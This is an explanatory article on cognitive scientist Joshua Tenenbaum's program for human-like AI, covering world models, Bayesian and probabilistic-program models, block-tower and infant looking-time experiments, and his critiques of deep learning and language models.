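# Joshua Tenenbaum's talks and interviews on the path to human-like AI

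## What does Tenenbaum want to build, and why study people to do it?

Joshua Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He builds mathematical models of how people think and learn, tests them in experiments on adults and children, and argues that engineers should build human-like artificial intelligence on the same principles. He calls this reverse-engineering the mind, which means explaining human thinking in the terms an engineer would need to build it. He first made this case when AI researchers were excited about deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Large language models (LLMs) have since come to dominate the field. These are the neural networks behind today's chatbots, and they learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

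Tenenbaum's father was one of Stanford's first PhDs in AI. Tenenbaum told Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) that he took a summer job with the psychologist Roger Shepard while studying physics at Yale in the early 1990s. Shepard was working on generalization, or how an animal that has had one good or bad experience with something knows which other things will turn out the same way. Tenenbaum has kept working on that question, which he usually phrases as how people get so much from so little.

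The main public appearances are these:

- January 2018: Tenenbaum's *Building machines that see, learn, and think like people* (2018), a lecture to an MIT course on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with a person's breadth). It circulated on the channel of the researcher and podcaster Lex Fridman.
- 2018: the interview with Ford, whose book collects conversations with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs.
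- 16 August 2022: Tenenbaum's *A Conversation with Josh Tenenbaum* (2022), an hour of students' questions at the Brains, Minds and Machines summer course.
- 2024: AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a fellowship programme that funds his work.
- 2024 and 2025: the talk "Scaling Intelligence the Human Way". He gave it at the mathematics institute IPAM in 2024. In 2025 he gave it to the Cognitive Science Society on 1 August, at MIT's computer science laboratory on 16 September (the date comes from MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Forum with Josh Tenenbaum* (2025)) and at the Collège de France.
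- Early 2026: Tenenbaum's *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), an essay in the journal *Daedalus* that grew out of the August keynote.
- 11 May 2026: a Stanford lecture, "What kind of symbolic system is the brain?", with an abstract in the Stanford Symbolic Systems Program's *SSP Distinguished Speaker Lecture* (2026).

### A machine that starts as a baby

At the end of the 2018 lecture, Tenenbaum said he could happily spend the rest of his career working on a system that "starts like a baby and learns like a child". He credits the idea to Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1950 in the same paper as the Turing test. Turing guessed that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with a little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Tenenbaum accepts the proposal, but he told Ford that babies start with much more structure than Turing supposed and learn in cleverer ways.

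Tenenbaum described to Ford a route in three stages that follow a child's development. In the first year and a half, a child develops a common-sense understanding of objects and of what other people are doing. From then until about three, the child builds language on that understanding, and afterwards uses language to learn everything else. Tenenbaum would start with the first stage rather than with a machine that talks. He would already consider a robot with the mind of an 18-month-old a kind of AGI.

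Tenenbaum wants to copy this path because it is "the only way that we know works". He made the same argument years later at a symposium, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in *What children can teach us about building better AI* (November 2025). A human child, he argued, is the only known learning system that reliably grows into full human intelligence from something less.

That is true, and it proves that a path exists. The path could still be long for engineers, because a baby is born with the results of a very long evolution, and somebody would have to build the equivalent. Ford asked whether deep learning, which starts nearly blank, might be standing in for evolution as well as for childhood. Tenenbaum thought the suggestion was reasonable but described evolution poorly, since evolution designs new structures, while deep learning adjusts the connections inside a structure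 that an engineer has fixed in advance.

In the AI2050 interview, Tenenbaum distinguished his goal, AI that "thinks like humans", from building synthetic humans, and compared the difference to flight. Someone who understands aerodynamics can build planes, rockets and balloons without having to reproduce big birds. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, used the same comparison in Ford's book to argue nearly the reverse. People who wanted to fly ended up with the Boeing 747, which is very unlike a bird, so he thought AI would quite likely work very differently from us. Both men want principles, but they differ over where to look for them. The comparison would favour Tenenbaum only if people had learned aerodynamics by studying birds, which neither man argues.

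He is also open to building machines that are less than whole persons. He told Ford that human-level AI would probably need a sense of self, meaning that it would have to choose its own problems and goals. Engineers now choose these for AI systems. But people can decide how much of a sense of self to give a machine, and a useful one might need little.

### The argument from history

Tenenbaum's other reason for studying people is that it has worked before. In the 2018 lecture, he showed students a set of old papers and asked them to notice where each had appeared. Most had come out in psychology journals. The set included work on Rosenblatt's perceptron, a one-layer neural network from the 1950s; Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference method for learning from rewards; and Elman's simple recurrent network, an ancestor of later networks that handle sequences. Tenenbaum credited a paper by Rumelhart,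 Hinton and colleagues with introducing backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and so which way to adjust it. That paper ran in *Nature*, but most of the group worked at an institute for cognitive science in San Diego. Tenenbaum concluded that psychologists laid the ground for the engineering by putting simple ideas about learning into the right mathematics.

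This is decent evidence that studying minds can help engineers, but much weaker evidence about where the next advance will come from. The slide showed successes. To estimate the odds, we would also need to know how many ideas from psychology went nowhere, and how many of AI's basic methods came from other fields. Even when a psychologist wrote a paper, its ideas may not have come from facts about people. Tenenbaum more or less concedes this in the AI2050 interview, where he complains that what AI took from brain science was "some little teeny thing many decades ago".

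Tenenbaum has named other causes too. He told the 2018 class that the video game industry had driven the development of the hardware behind current AI. In 2022 he credited shared programming tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch at least as much as data and computing power for the rise of neural networks. The biggest advance since the lecture, LLMs, came instead from companies scaling up what Tenenbaum's 2026 essay calls "a single idea from machine learning", the transformer architecture.

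Tenenbaum's claim in 2018 was more careful than the slide. He said reverse-engineering was the route to human-like AI with the highest expected value, but he didn't say industry's methods could never get there. He also said companies wanted results within about two years, so slower ideas had to be developed elsewhere. That was a fair point in 2018, but it is harder to make now that, as he himself writes, companies have put many billions into a single long-term bet.

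Tenenbaum has another reason to study people that doesn't depend on any of this. He sees the largest questions as scientific, and building things as a way to check the answers. He told Ford that many theories can fit a set of data about human behaviour, but a theory that can't solve the problem the brain solves is probably wrong.

### World models, Bayesian inference and probabilistic programs

All of Tenenbaum's talks rest on the claim that people think with world models. A world model is an internal representation of how things work that can be run forward to predict, imagine and plan. He contrasts this with pattern recognition, which means learning from many examples to map inputs to outputs, and was already doing so in a 2015 summer lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare. To demonstrate the idea to the 2018 class, he asked people how far away the nearest wall behind them was, without turning round.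 Everyone had an answer, five, ten or twenty metres depending on where they sat, even though they couldn't see the wall. Nobody measured the distances, so this was only an illustration.

Models like this have to cope with thin evidence, and for that Tenenbaum uses Bayesian inference: updating the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts what was observed. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $d$,

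$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $P(h)$ is how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand (the prior), and $P(d \mid h)$ is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The denominator sums over all the competing hypotheses so that their probabilities add up to 1.

An example he gave Ford shows why this appeals to him. Someone who has never seen a touchscreen watches a finger swipe across the glass and sees the screen light up. To use made-up numbers, suppose the watcher starts with a 10% belief that swiping controls the screen. The screen would light up after 90% of swipes if that were true, and after 1% by coincidence if it weren't. After one successful swipe, the probability that swiping controls the screen is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or about 91%. After a second, it is about 99.9%.

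Two examples are enough only because the watcher already knew that screens rarely light up at random. Tenenbaum says he turned his attention to babies in the decade before 2018 to find out where such knowledge comes from.

A probabilistic program is computer code with random choices in it, which describes how a situation could have come about and can be run backwards from evidence to causes. The touchscreen takes five lines:

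```
controls = flip(0.1)
if controls: lights = flip(0.9)
else:        lights = flip(0.01)
observe(lights)
return controls
```

The command `flip(0.1)` returns true one time in ten. Without the `observe` line, the program generates random touchscreen scenarios. In a million runs, the screen lights up in about 99,000. The `observe` line keeps only those runs, and `controls`, set in the first line, is true in about 90,000 of them, or 91%, which matches the formula's answer. Running a program backwards amounts to this kind of filtering, though practical systems use faster methods than throwing most of the runs away.

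The formula would be enough for a case this small. Programs are useful when the model has to contain something complicated, such as a physics simulator or another person's planning. In 2022 Tenenbaum told the students that they couldn't represent someone else's thoughts with statisticians' regression models, and that they would need to make inferences about the algorithms running in the other person's head.

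### Three traditions in one toolkit

Tenenbaum presents probabilistic programs as a way to join three traditions in AI, each of which has gone in and out of fashion. Symbolic AI represents knowledge precisely in formal languages such as logic or code, and it can build large ideas out of small, reusable ones. The probabilistic tradition handles uncertainty and sparse data. Neural networks run many simple computations in parallel and improve through small adjustments, which makes them very good at finding patterns.

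He told Ford that the usual history, in which symbols failed and were replaced by statistics and then by neural networks, is "very much a false narrative". In the 2000s his group developed Church, a programming language that added probability to the kind of mathematics underlying Lisp. Church could be slow, because working backwards through a rich program can take a very long time. Neural networks help by making quick guesses about where to look. He compared this to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, in which a neural network guides an older kind of search through possible moves.

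When Ford asked in 2018 whether he imagined a hybrid, Tenenbaum answered that "we actually have it". Earlier that year, he had told the MIT class that the newer probabilistic programming tools were "very, very alpha". Both descriptions can be true of a prototype, but the second better indicates what an engineer could have done with it. Ford reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, had been very dismissive of the idea of a hybrid.

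The meaning of "symbolic" has since broadened. In the abstract that the Stanford Symbolic Systems Program published for the May 2026 lecture, a world model counts as a symbolic system in some sense even if it exists only implicitly, in the weights of a neural network. According to the same abstract, how the brain physically carries out such computations "remains elusive". Under this broader definition, a neural network may or may not have the kind of model Tenenbaum is after.

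### How long, what for, and at what risk

In the 2018 lecture, Tenenbaum presented a roadmap and estimated that the whole agenda would take about 50 years, "maybe shorter, maybe longer". The agenda included consciousness, how words get their meaning, how children really learn, culture and creativity. He estimated that visual intelligence would take 5 to 10 years, which meant between early 2023 and early 2028. By visual intelligence he meant that a machine would have to keep track of the space around it and of what the people there want and are attending to, as well as label pictures. In the interview with Ford, he gave no date for AGI, but he called it "completely possible" and said the timing would depend on what people chose to pursue.

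The list of uses Tenenbaum gives for his research has grown. In 2018 he wanted robots that could help around the house without instructions, as toddlers sometimes do, and machines that run on far less power. He told the class that his daughter had written 300 lines of code the day before on the energy from one burrito. AI2050's *Josh Tenenbaum*, a profile of his project, promises AI as broadly useful as LLMs that people can "trust, teach, and learn from". Tenenbaum's 2026 essay adds treatments for mental illness, better diagnosis of developmental disabilities, better teaching and better economic models. These additions depend more on understanding minds than on building machines, and the essay doesn't develop any of them in detail.

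Tenenbaum says little about risk in these talks, and most of what he does say is in reply to direct questions from Ford. He said superintelligent machines might take over in the far future, but he wasn't especially worried, partly because nobody knew how to give a machine a sense of self. He worried more about people using powerful algorithms for selfish or evil ends, and about privacy, manipulation, jobs that vanish within a working lifetime, and the energy computing uses. On regulation, he said only that he wished governments and the technology industry were less hostile to each other.

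Ford then raised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that work on controlling a superintelligence should start now because it might take longer than building one. Tenenbaum agreed that people should think about it, but he thought the practical need was far off. He found safety researchers' idea of a value "very simplistic and maybe naive", and wanted cognitive scientists to work out what human values are and how people learn them before anyone tried to put them into machines. That doesn't really answer Bostrom, whose point was about how long the work takes. If nobody yet knows what a value is in engineering terms, that sounds like a reason to hurry. The 2026 essay discusses benefits and doesn't return to the question, although the British Academy's *Dr Joshua Tenenbaum FBA*, written for his election as an International Fellow in 2026, lists "safe and pro-human" among the qualities his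 models are meant to give AI.

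## What does he say people understand before they can talk?

In the 2018 lecture, Tenenbaum described an 18-month-old's common sense as "the game engine in the head".

A game engine is software that saves video game designers from writing everything from scratch. One part draws the scene, and another, the physics engine, works out how things fall and collide, using shortcuts that look right and run fast. Simple planning programs control the other characters, so a guard can look around, notice the player and give chase. Tenenbaum guesses that evolution has built something like these tools into the brain, and that the mind runs them with some randomness to allow for what it doesn't know.

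The physics engine would explain intuitive physics, people's everyday sense of how objects move, fall, collide and support one another. The planning programs would explain intuitive psychology, people's sense of what others want, believe and intend.

### Red and yellow blocks

Tenenbaum's main evidence about physics comes from adults. He showed the 2018 class pictures of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table, and asked which colour was more likely to end up on the floor if something bumped the table hard. The students called out answers, sometimes quickly and together, sometimes more slowly and with less agreement. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, had compared people's answers on this task with those of a computer model. The model works in four steps:

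1. **Reconstruct the scene.** The model starts from a three-dimensional description of the table and the blocks.
2. **Add uncertainty.** People can't see exactly where everything is, so the model shifts the blocks by small random amounts, typically about a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side. It also tries bumps of different strengths and directions.
3. **Simulate.** A physics engine plays each version of the scene forward in small steps of time.
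4. **Average.** The model works out what fraction of the fallen blocks are red in each run, then averages over the runs.

In a made-up example, red blocks make up 80%, 100% and 90% of the blocks that fall in three simulations. The average is 90%, so the answer is a fairly confident "red". The simulations can be rough because the question needs only a rough answer. Tenenbaum showed the class the same scene with a small bump and then with a big one. The blocks landed in different places, but both times the yellow ones went over the edge and few or none of the red ones did.

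In the experiment, ten people judged 60 scenes, which combined 12 arrangements of blocks with five tables. Four had obstacles along their edges that could stop blocks from falling off. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely yellow" to "definitely red". In one condition an arrow showed where the bump would come from, and in the other people had to consider bumps from any direction.

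The model's answers correlated with people's average answers at 0.89 without the arrow and 0.86 with it, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. When Battaglia and colleagues made the model ignore the obstacles, the correlations fell to 0.68 and 0.64. When the model ignored the arrow, the correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, which could be chance. They estimated that a person runs only about three to seven simulations per judgment, based on how much people's answers varied between trials.

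### No training on the task, and the same mistakes

Tenenbaum stressed to the class that the model does all this without any learning, since nobody had trained it on scenes labelled "red" or "yellow". This matters because pattern recognition, as he describes it, needs many examples, while the students could answer an odd question the first time they heard it. The same simulations can answer other questions, whereas a system trained only to label scenes "red" or "yellow" would need new examples. When Battaglia and colleagues asked which way a tower would fall, the model's answer was within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89% of the towers.

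"Without any learning" needs some qualification. Programmers had already written the physics into the engine. The researchers also gave the model the true layout of each scene, with noise added, so it didn't have to infer the blocks' positions from a picture. They set the amount of uncertainty about position and the strength of small stray forces to match people's answers in their first experiment. But nearby values also fitted well, and they kept the position setting for the later experiments.

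In that first experiment, 13 people judged whether each of 60 ten-block towers would fall. They were right only 66% of the time. Their answers correlated at 0.92 with the model's, but only at 0.64 with what the towers would really do. Practice didn't seem to help, and ten new people who never saw the outcomes gave almost the same average answers.

One of the towers was stable, but only barely. People rated it among the most unstable in the set, and the model gave it a very high probability of falling, because most towers that differ from it slightly do fall. A model that calculated the physics perfectly would have judged this tower correctly, so it couldn't explain why people got it wrong. In 2022 Tenenbaum told students that artists exploit the same illusion in sculptures that look as if they should topple. He thinks psychology has done best with models that match people's failures as well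 as their successes.

### Is it really simulation?

An older line of research seems to count against the idea that people have a physics engine in their heads. Many people expect an object that has been moving along a curved path to keep curving, though it would go straight. Battaglia and colleagues replied that most people in those early studies usually gave the right answer, and that people do better with concrete scenes. A 2024 review, *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding*, attributes such errors to the demands of the experiments or treats them as harmless in practice. But even harmless errors need explaining, and uncertainty about an object's position doesn't obviously explain these. It would spread people's guesses around the straight path, and it isn't clear why it would bend them all the same way.

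Another criticism, in *Life and Understanding* (2016), is that a physics engine could match people's answers without revealing how the brain reaches them. Battaglia and colleagues had tested one alternative, in which people judge by visible features such as the heights and positions of the blocks. It did worse than the physics engine in every experiment. That is good evidence against simple shortcuts, but it doesn't rule out a more general set of rules about how things behave. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) reports evidence that people have a mental resource specifically for physics, but says it might still run on rules like these.

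Simulation may also be only part of what people do. Battaglia and colleagues saw signs that people fall back on rules of thumb when a simulation would require too much time or precision. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (2019) extends the approach to liquids and raises the same possibility for cases where people have little experience. Nobody has yet settled when people switch from simulation to another kind of reasoning.

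### What surprises a one-year-old

Tenenbaum relies on looking times to study what babies understand, because babies, like adults, tend to look longer at things that surprise them. Adults' judgments can't show what a baby understands, since adults have spent decades around falling objects.

In *Pure reasoning in 12-month-old infants as probabilistic inference* (2011), Téglás, Vul and colleagues showed infants animations of four objects, three alike and one different, bouncing around a container with an opening. One object came out while a cover hid the scene. The researchers varied how far the objects were from the exit and how long the cover stayed on.

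According to MIT News, when the cover was on for only 0.04 seconds, infants were surprised if an object far from the exit came out. When it was on for two seconds, distance mattered less, and they were surprised only if the object unlike the others came out first. At intermediate times, both distance and the type of object mattered.

A simulation would produce this pattern. A distant object can't reach the exit in 0.04 seconds. After two seconds of bouncing, any of the four could be near the exit, so the odd one has roughly a one in four chance of coming out first. The team's model simulated the possible movements and accurately predicted how long infants would look at a dozen versions of the scene. Tenenbaum said in Live Science's *Babies Are Capable of Complex Reasoning* that babies' knowledge of objects "is not a gut feeling" and that they were doing "some kind of rational, probabilistic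 reasoning".

Two of his co-authors were more cautious. Cesana-Arlotti, Téglás and Bonatti (2012), in *The Probable and the Possible at 12 Months*, discuss two other ways infants might judge what is likely: listing and counting the possible outcomes, or comparing the object that came out with the mix in the container. Either could explain the result of an earlier experiment in which a bar kept the three matching objects from reaching the exit. Infants looked longer when one of those three came out, so they weren't simply drawn to the one that was different. The chapter concludes that the evidence doesn't single out one theory. But simulation explains why distance matters less after a longer wait, which neither counting nor comparing does by itself.

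Looking times also have limits as a measure. Teglas and Bonatti (2016), in *Infants anticipate probabilistic but not deterministic outcomes*, point out that surprise at something that has already happened is different from predicting it. Total looking time can also miss differences in where infants look. Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016), in *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, showed 8- to 11-month-olds a ball drawn from a container in which none, half or all of the balls were that colour. As in some earlier studies, total looking time did not differ with the odds, but an eye tracker showed that the odds affected which parts of the scene the infants looked at.

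### How much does it want to get there?

To illustrate intuitive psychology, Tenenbaum told the 2018 class about a study he had worked on with infant researchers at Harvard. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 infants cartoons of a circle trying to reach other shapes. To reach the square, the circle jumped over a low wall but turned back at a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped over the medium wall but turned back at a high one. The circle then stood on level ground between the two shapes and chose one.

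The reasoning the researchers attribute to infants starts from a simple equation. The utility $U$ of an action is the reward $R$ of reaching the goal minus the cost $C$ of getting there:

$$U = R - C$$

Suppose jumping the low wall takes 1 unit of effort, the medium wall 3 and the high wall 5. A sensible agent jumps only if the reward is worth more than the effort. The circle jumped the medium wall for the triangle but refused to jump the high one, so the triangle is worth between 3 and 5 to it. It jumped the low wall for the square but refused to jump the medium one, so the square is worth between 1 and 3. The circle should therefore choose the triangle when both are equally easy to reach. In the researchers' own model, the agent is more likely to take better actions but not certain to, so the model gives a range of probable values instead of hard limits.

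Infants looked longer when the circle chose the square, as they should if they expected it to choose the triangle. Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with ramps of different steepness and with gaps of different widths:

| Obstacle | Infants | Average looking time, circle chose the square | Average looking time, circle chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
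| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The circle reached each shape equally often, so infants couldn't simply have counted its visits. They also couldn't have relied on a rule such as "it likes whatever it climbs higher for", because the jumps over the gaps were all the same height. Liu and colleagues compared several models, and only the one that combined general ideas of cost and reward could explain all these results and some older ones.

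Tenenbaum told the class that infants seemed to be sensitive to physical work, meaning force applied over a distance. The paper leaves open whether infants think in terms of physical work, the feeling of making an effort, or both. *Better Together* (2024) later supported the broader idea that infants expect agents to save effort. In that study, 14-month-olds looked for an average of 10.3 seconds when an agent took the harder way to a goal and 8.1 seconds when it took the easier way.

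These studies support Tenenbaum's claim that children understand a lot about objects and goals before they can talk about them, but not the stronger claim in his 2026 essay that the capacity to model the world and choose actions is among the functions of brains that "exist from the start". A ten-month-old has had ten months to watch people and objects, and Liu and colleagues say their results don't bear on where the ability comes from. Tenenbaum told the 2018 class that the basic learning behind intuitive physics happens between birth and 12 months. His two views could both be true if babies start with a general engine and learn the details, but testing that would require studying much younger infants.

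### Working back from a reach to a goal

Inverse planning means inferring someone's goal by working out which goal would make their actions a sensible plan. To demonstrate it, Tenenbaum played the 2018 class a slow-motion video of a woman reaching towards a grid of 16 objects, and asked people to raise a hand when they knew which one she wanted. Most hands were up at about the moment when his group's model reached an answer, well before she touched anything. This was an informal show of hands rather than an experiment.

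The model contains a simulated human body and a program that plans movements for it. For each of the 16 objects, the program works out the reach that would use the least energy. The model then compares these plans with the woman's movement so far and uses Bayesian inference to update the probability that she is reaching for each object.

Here is the calculation for an illustration with only two objects, a cup and a book. Before the woman moves, each is equally likely to be her goal. Her hand then drifts left, which she would do with probability 0.6 if she wanted the cup and 0.2 if she wanted the book. The probability that she wants the cup is now

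$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

If her next movement favours the cup by the same ratio, the probability rises to 0.9.

Tenenbaum granted that an engineer could instead train a system on many videos of people reaching. He responded with another video, in which a man reaches strangely high because a pane of glass is in his way. A system that had learned only what ordinary reaches look like might well misinterpret this one, but a planner that accounts for the glass would identify the high reach as the efficient one.

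### Helping and hindering

In the same video, a second man sees what the first one wants and hands it to him. To understand that, Tenenbaum puts one planner inside another. The helper has a model of the other man's planning, and he chooses actions that he expects will leave the other man better off. Someone who hinders does the opposite. Written as an equation, the idea is roughly

$$U_{\text{helper}} = a \times (\text{expected } U_{\text{other}}) - C_{\text{helper}}$$

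where $a$ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer.

Suppose the object is worth 5 to the man and the effort of reaching over the glass subtracts 4. He gains 1 if he gets it himself and 5 if someone hands it to him. If $a$ is 0.5 and the effort of handing it over subtracts 1 for the second man, then helping is worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 to him, while doing nothing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so he helps. An onlooker can also reason backwards from what the second man does to work out whether $a$ is positive or negative.

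Tenenbaum showed the class another video of the kind of behaviour he wants to explain, from experiments by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello. A man with his arms full of books keeps bumping into a closed cabinet. An 18-month-old walks over, opens the doors, looks up at the man's face and then down at his hands, apparently expecting him to put the books in. Tenenbaum said his group had used nested planners to describe how infants understand helping and hindering in a range of scenes.

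Toddlers seem to take effort into account when they judge helpers. The preference reported in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) has at least two possible explanations. Toddlers may notice only that one task is harder, or they may infer that whoever takes on the harder task wants the goal more. Only the second explanation needs something like the reasoning in Liu's experiments.

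### Do the models only confirm their own assumptions?

At the 2022 summer school, a doctoral student in theoretical neuroscience objected to Tenenbaum that models like these assume a lot, including that the mind does Bayesian inference and that it is close to optimal at a particular task. The student asked how a researcher can tell whether the results support those assumptions or merely reflect them, and added that a neural network that learns from data seems to assume much less.

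Tenenbaum answered that all science involves assumptions. Neural networks also involve plenty once someone claims that their parts correspond to parts of the brain. He said his own assumptions weren't axioms, and that some had changed over the years as data came in. Researchers test a particular model by checking its detailed predictions, including its predictions of people's mistakes. They can't directly test the broad idea that the mind does approximate probabilistic inference, or the broad idea that the brain is some kind of neural network.

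This is a good defence of the individual models. The block-tower model could have failed, and versions of it without uncertainty or without obstacles fit people's answers less well. The full model also did well on new tasks with few changes to its settings, which would be hard to explain if the researchers had only built in the answers they wanted.

The reply defends the broad idea less well. Most of the losing models in the 2013 study were cut-down versions of the winner, so their results show which parts a simulation needs, but are less informative about whether people simulate at all. If a model's failure doesn't count against the framework because someone can always build another, then a model's success isn't strong evidence for it either. The fairest test would be to track, over many tasks, how often each approach predicts people's answers before anyone has adjusted it to fit them. Battaglia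 and colleagues made that easier by putting their scenes and data online and inviting others to build a better model.

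## What did he say deep learning lacked, and what does he say language models lack?

Tenenbaum told the 2018 class that practical AI had finally arrived, but there still wasn't "any real AI". Engineers had built what he called "AI technologies", each of which did one thing that people used to think only humans could do. AlphaGo, for example, couldn't drive a car or tell anyone that Go is a game. His daughter, by contrast, had recently taught herself chess from a handful of games, without anyone having to engineer her for it.

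He thought deep learning had perhaps come close to solving pattern recognition, but that intelligence also involves modelling the world: explaining what we see, imagining things we haven't seen, planning how to make them real, and building new models as we learn. In his keynote abstract that July, *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People* (2018), he wrote more bluntly that no machine yet built had anything like the common sense of a one-year-old.

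One of his group's systems shows what he had in mind. MIT Technology Review's *Boosting AI's IQ* (2018) describes how Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum represented a handwritten letter as a small program for drawing it, instead of as a pattern of pixels. They showed the system a single unfamiliar letter and asked it for a similar one. People did the same task, and the vast majority of judges couldn't tell which characters came from the machine. Ordinary systems at the time needed thousands of examples to learn letters. But the researchers had already built in knowledge of how people draw, by filming 20 people drawing unfamiliar letters and designing the system around what they saw.

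### The caption bot and the game on the grass

Tenenbaum showed the class what pattern recognition leaves out by going through a few days' output from a Twitter bot. Every couple of hours, the bot took a random picture from the web and posted a Microsoft system's caption for it. He gave "a person on a field playing football" an A. Another caption described a group of people on top of a mountain, but as far as he could tell, there was nobody there. He explained that the system's training pictures had a lot of people in them, so it tended to detect people.

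Captioning systems had already beaten human accuracy on pictures held back from the collection they learned from, but random pictures from the web were a harder test. Tenenbaum argued that a system that makes the kinds of errors seen on these web pictures probably isn't doing what people do, even when its caption is right. He tried to choose representative examples but admitted favouring funny ones, so we can't use them to estimate how often the system failed.

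He borrowed another picture from a blog post by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI research. In it, Barack Obama presses his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to know that scales respond to force, that the man on the scale can't see the foot, and that the smiling people can. The captioning system produced "a group of people standing next to a man in a suit and tie". Karpathy told Tenenbaum by email that he didn't believe the field had made very much progress since he wrote the post about five years earlier.

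Tenenbaum had also photographed a game of tic-tac-toe, marked out with ropes on the grass outside his holiday hotel. A child could see which move would win, but the captioning system described the photo as a close-up of a sign. A simple program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly without any learning, but Tenenbaum wanted a machine that could look at rope on a lawn, recognize a game, and work out what to do next.

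Captioning is no longer a good example of what AI can't do. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) assumes that recent models describe scenes fluently and tests whether they can predict what happens next. The complaint that each system does only one thing is also out of date. In the abstract that MIT CSAIL published for his September 2025 talk, Tenenbaum conceded that leading systems can take in any language and produce reasonable responses. He had already said in 2018 that scaling up industry's methods might work, but that it wasn't the best bet.

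### From recognizing patterns to approximating functions

By August 2022, Tenenbaum was drawing the contrast differently. He told the summer-school students that researchers who use neural networks treat the brain as a device with inputs and outputs, and train a network to approximate the function connecting them. Cognitive scientists also want to know what happens between input and output, where he thinks people build models of the world, including models of one another. "I'm not against that approach," he said of the networks, and he sometimes used it himself.

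This criticism is subtler than the one about captions, and harder to test. He also told the students that deep networks can approximate arbitrary functions. If that's right, a big enough network could in principle reproduce any pattern of behaviour, so the objection has to be about how much data the network needs, how well it performs in situations unlike that data, or what happens inside it. A network might also learn to predict falling blocks by developing something like a model of them, in which case it would be doing both of the things he was contrasting.

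He pointed out that networks need many more training examples than any animal gets in its lifetime, but added that training a network may correspond to something like evolution rather than one animal's learning. This possibility weakens any direct comparison between a network's training data and a child's experience, including the one he made two years later.

### Scaling up and growing up

In the 2024 interview with AI2050, Tenenbaum's target was the language model. He said companies were scaling up, which means adding data and computing power to a simple learner, whereas children grow up, developing from a capable start. He drew three contrasts:

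| | Language models, as he describes them | People, as he describes them |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Emerges at the end of learning | Is there at the start and makes learning possible |
| New situations | Handled well if they resemble the training data | Handled by running a model of the world |
| Language | Thinking comes from training on language | Thinking comes first and makes language easier to learn |

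He illustrated the second contrast with COVID. When the pandemic began, epidemiologists had no data on the new disease, but their models of how epidemics spread let them make reasonable guesses. He thinks everyone reasons this way informally about objects and people.

For the third contrast, he pointed out that three- and four-year-olds already use language well after hearing far less of it than a language model needs. His colleague Evelina Fedorenko gave evidence from the brain at an MIT symposium that autumn, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. She described people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage, who could still think logically, and said that the brain's language regions are inactive when people solve a Sudoku. This is good evidence that human thought doesn't depend on language from moment to moment, but it doesn't show that a machine can't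 learn to think from language, since people have written down a great deal of their thinking.

The interview is less reliable as a description of how companies now make these models. Tenenbaum described a simple, even "dumb", mechanism that learns to predict the next piece of text. Training still starts that way, but companies then add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. If the score depends on whether a program runs or an answer is correct, the model can learn to find solutions that nobody wrote down for it. Many models can also run code and search the web.

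Tenenbaum's 2026 essay calls OpenAI's o1 model "reasoning-trained" and mentions coding agents, but it still describes scaling as learning to predict patterns and hoping that everything else emerges. He also thinks the industry has it backwards when it makes language the source of thinking and treats everything else as a tool. The first contrast still holds for reinforcement learning, since the intelligence still comes from training. Reinforcement learning weakens the second, because a model that practises on problems isn't limited to imitating the solutions in its data.

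### A CAPTCHA and two maths contests

At the same symposium, Tenenbaum showed a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that website visitors read to prove they are human. The audience easily read the word "uncertainty". A generative AI system answered "CAPTCHA" and, when asked how confident it was, replied that it was highly certain.

The joke involved only one image and one system, which the published account doesn't name. Text like this is no longer much of an obstacle. *HLL* (2026) tested AI agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA and found that transcribing text was the easiest, with several models perfect or nearly so. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, still made mistakes when it had to select icons in the right order.

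At the symposium, Tenenbaum also said it was odd that AI can beat biologists at protein folding without knowing what a protein is. He had made the same point about AlphaGo. It was true of the specialized protein-folding system, but by 2024 plenty of chatbots could explain what a protein is. His remark holds only if we judge each system separately, and by then the most prominent systems were general ones.

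The 2026 essay makes a better version of the argument, about what Karpathy had named "jagged" intelligence. A jagged system does some very hard tasks superbly and some much easier ones surprisingly badly. Tenenbaum writes that o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high school students on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest, but couldn't play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, in December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

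He doesn't name the children's contest or cite a source for the score, so readers can't check whether the model lost marks on the mathematics, on reading the diagrams or on something else. GPT-5.2 is the newest model the essay discusses, and companies have released several generations since. The tic-tac-toe example is a year older.

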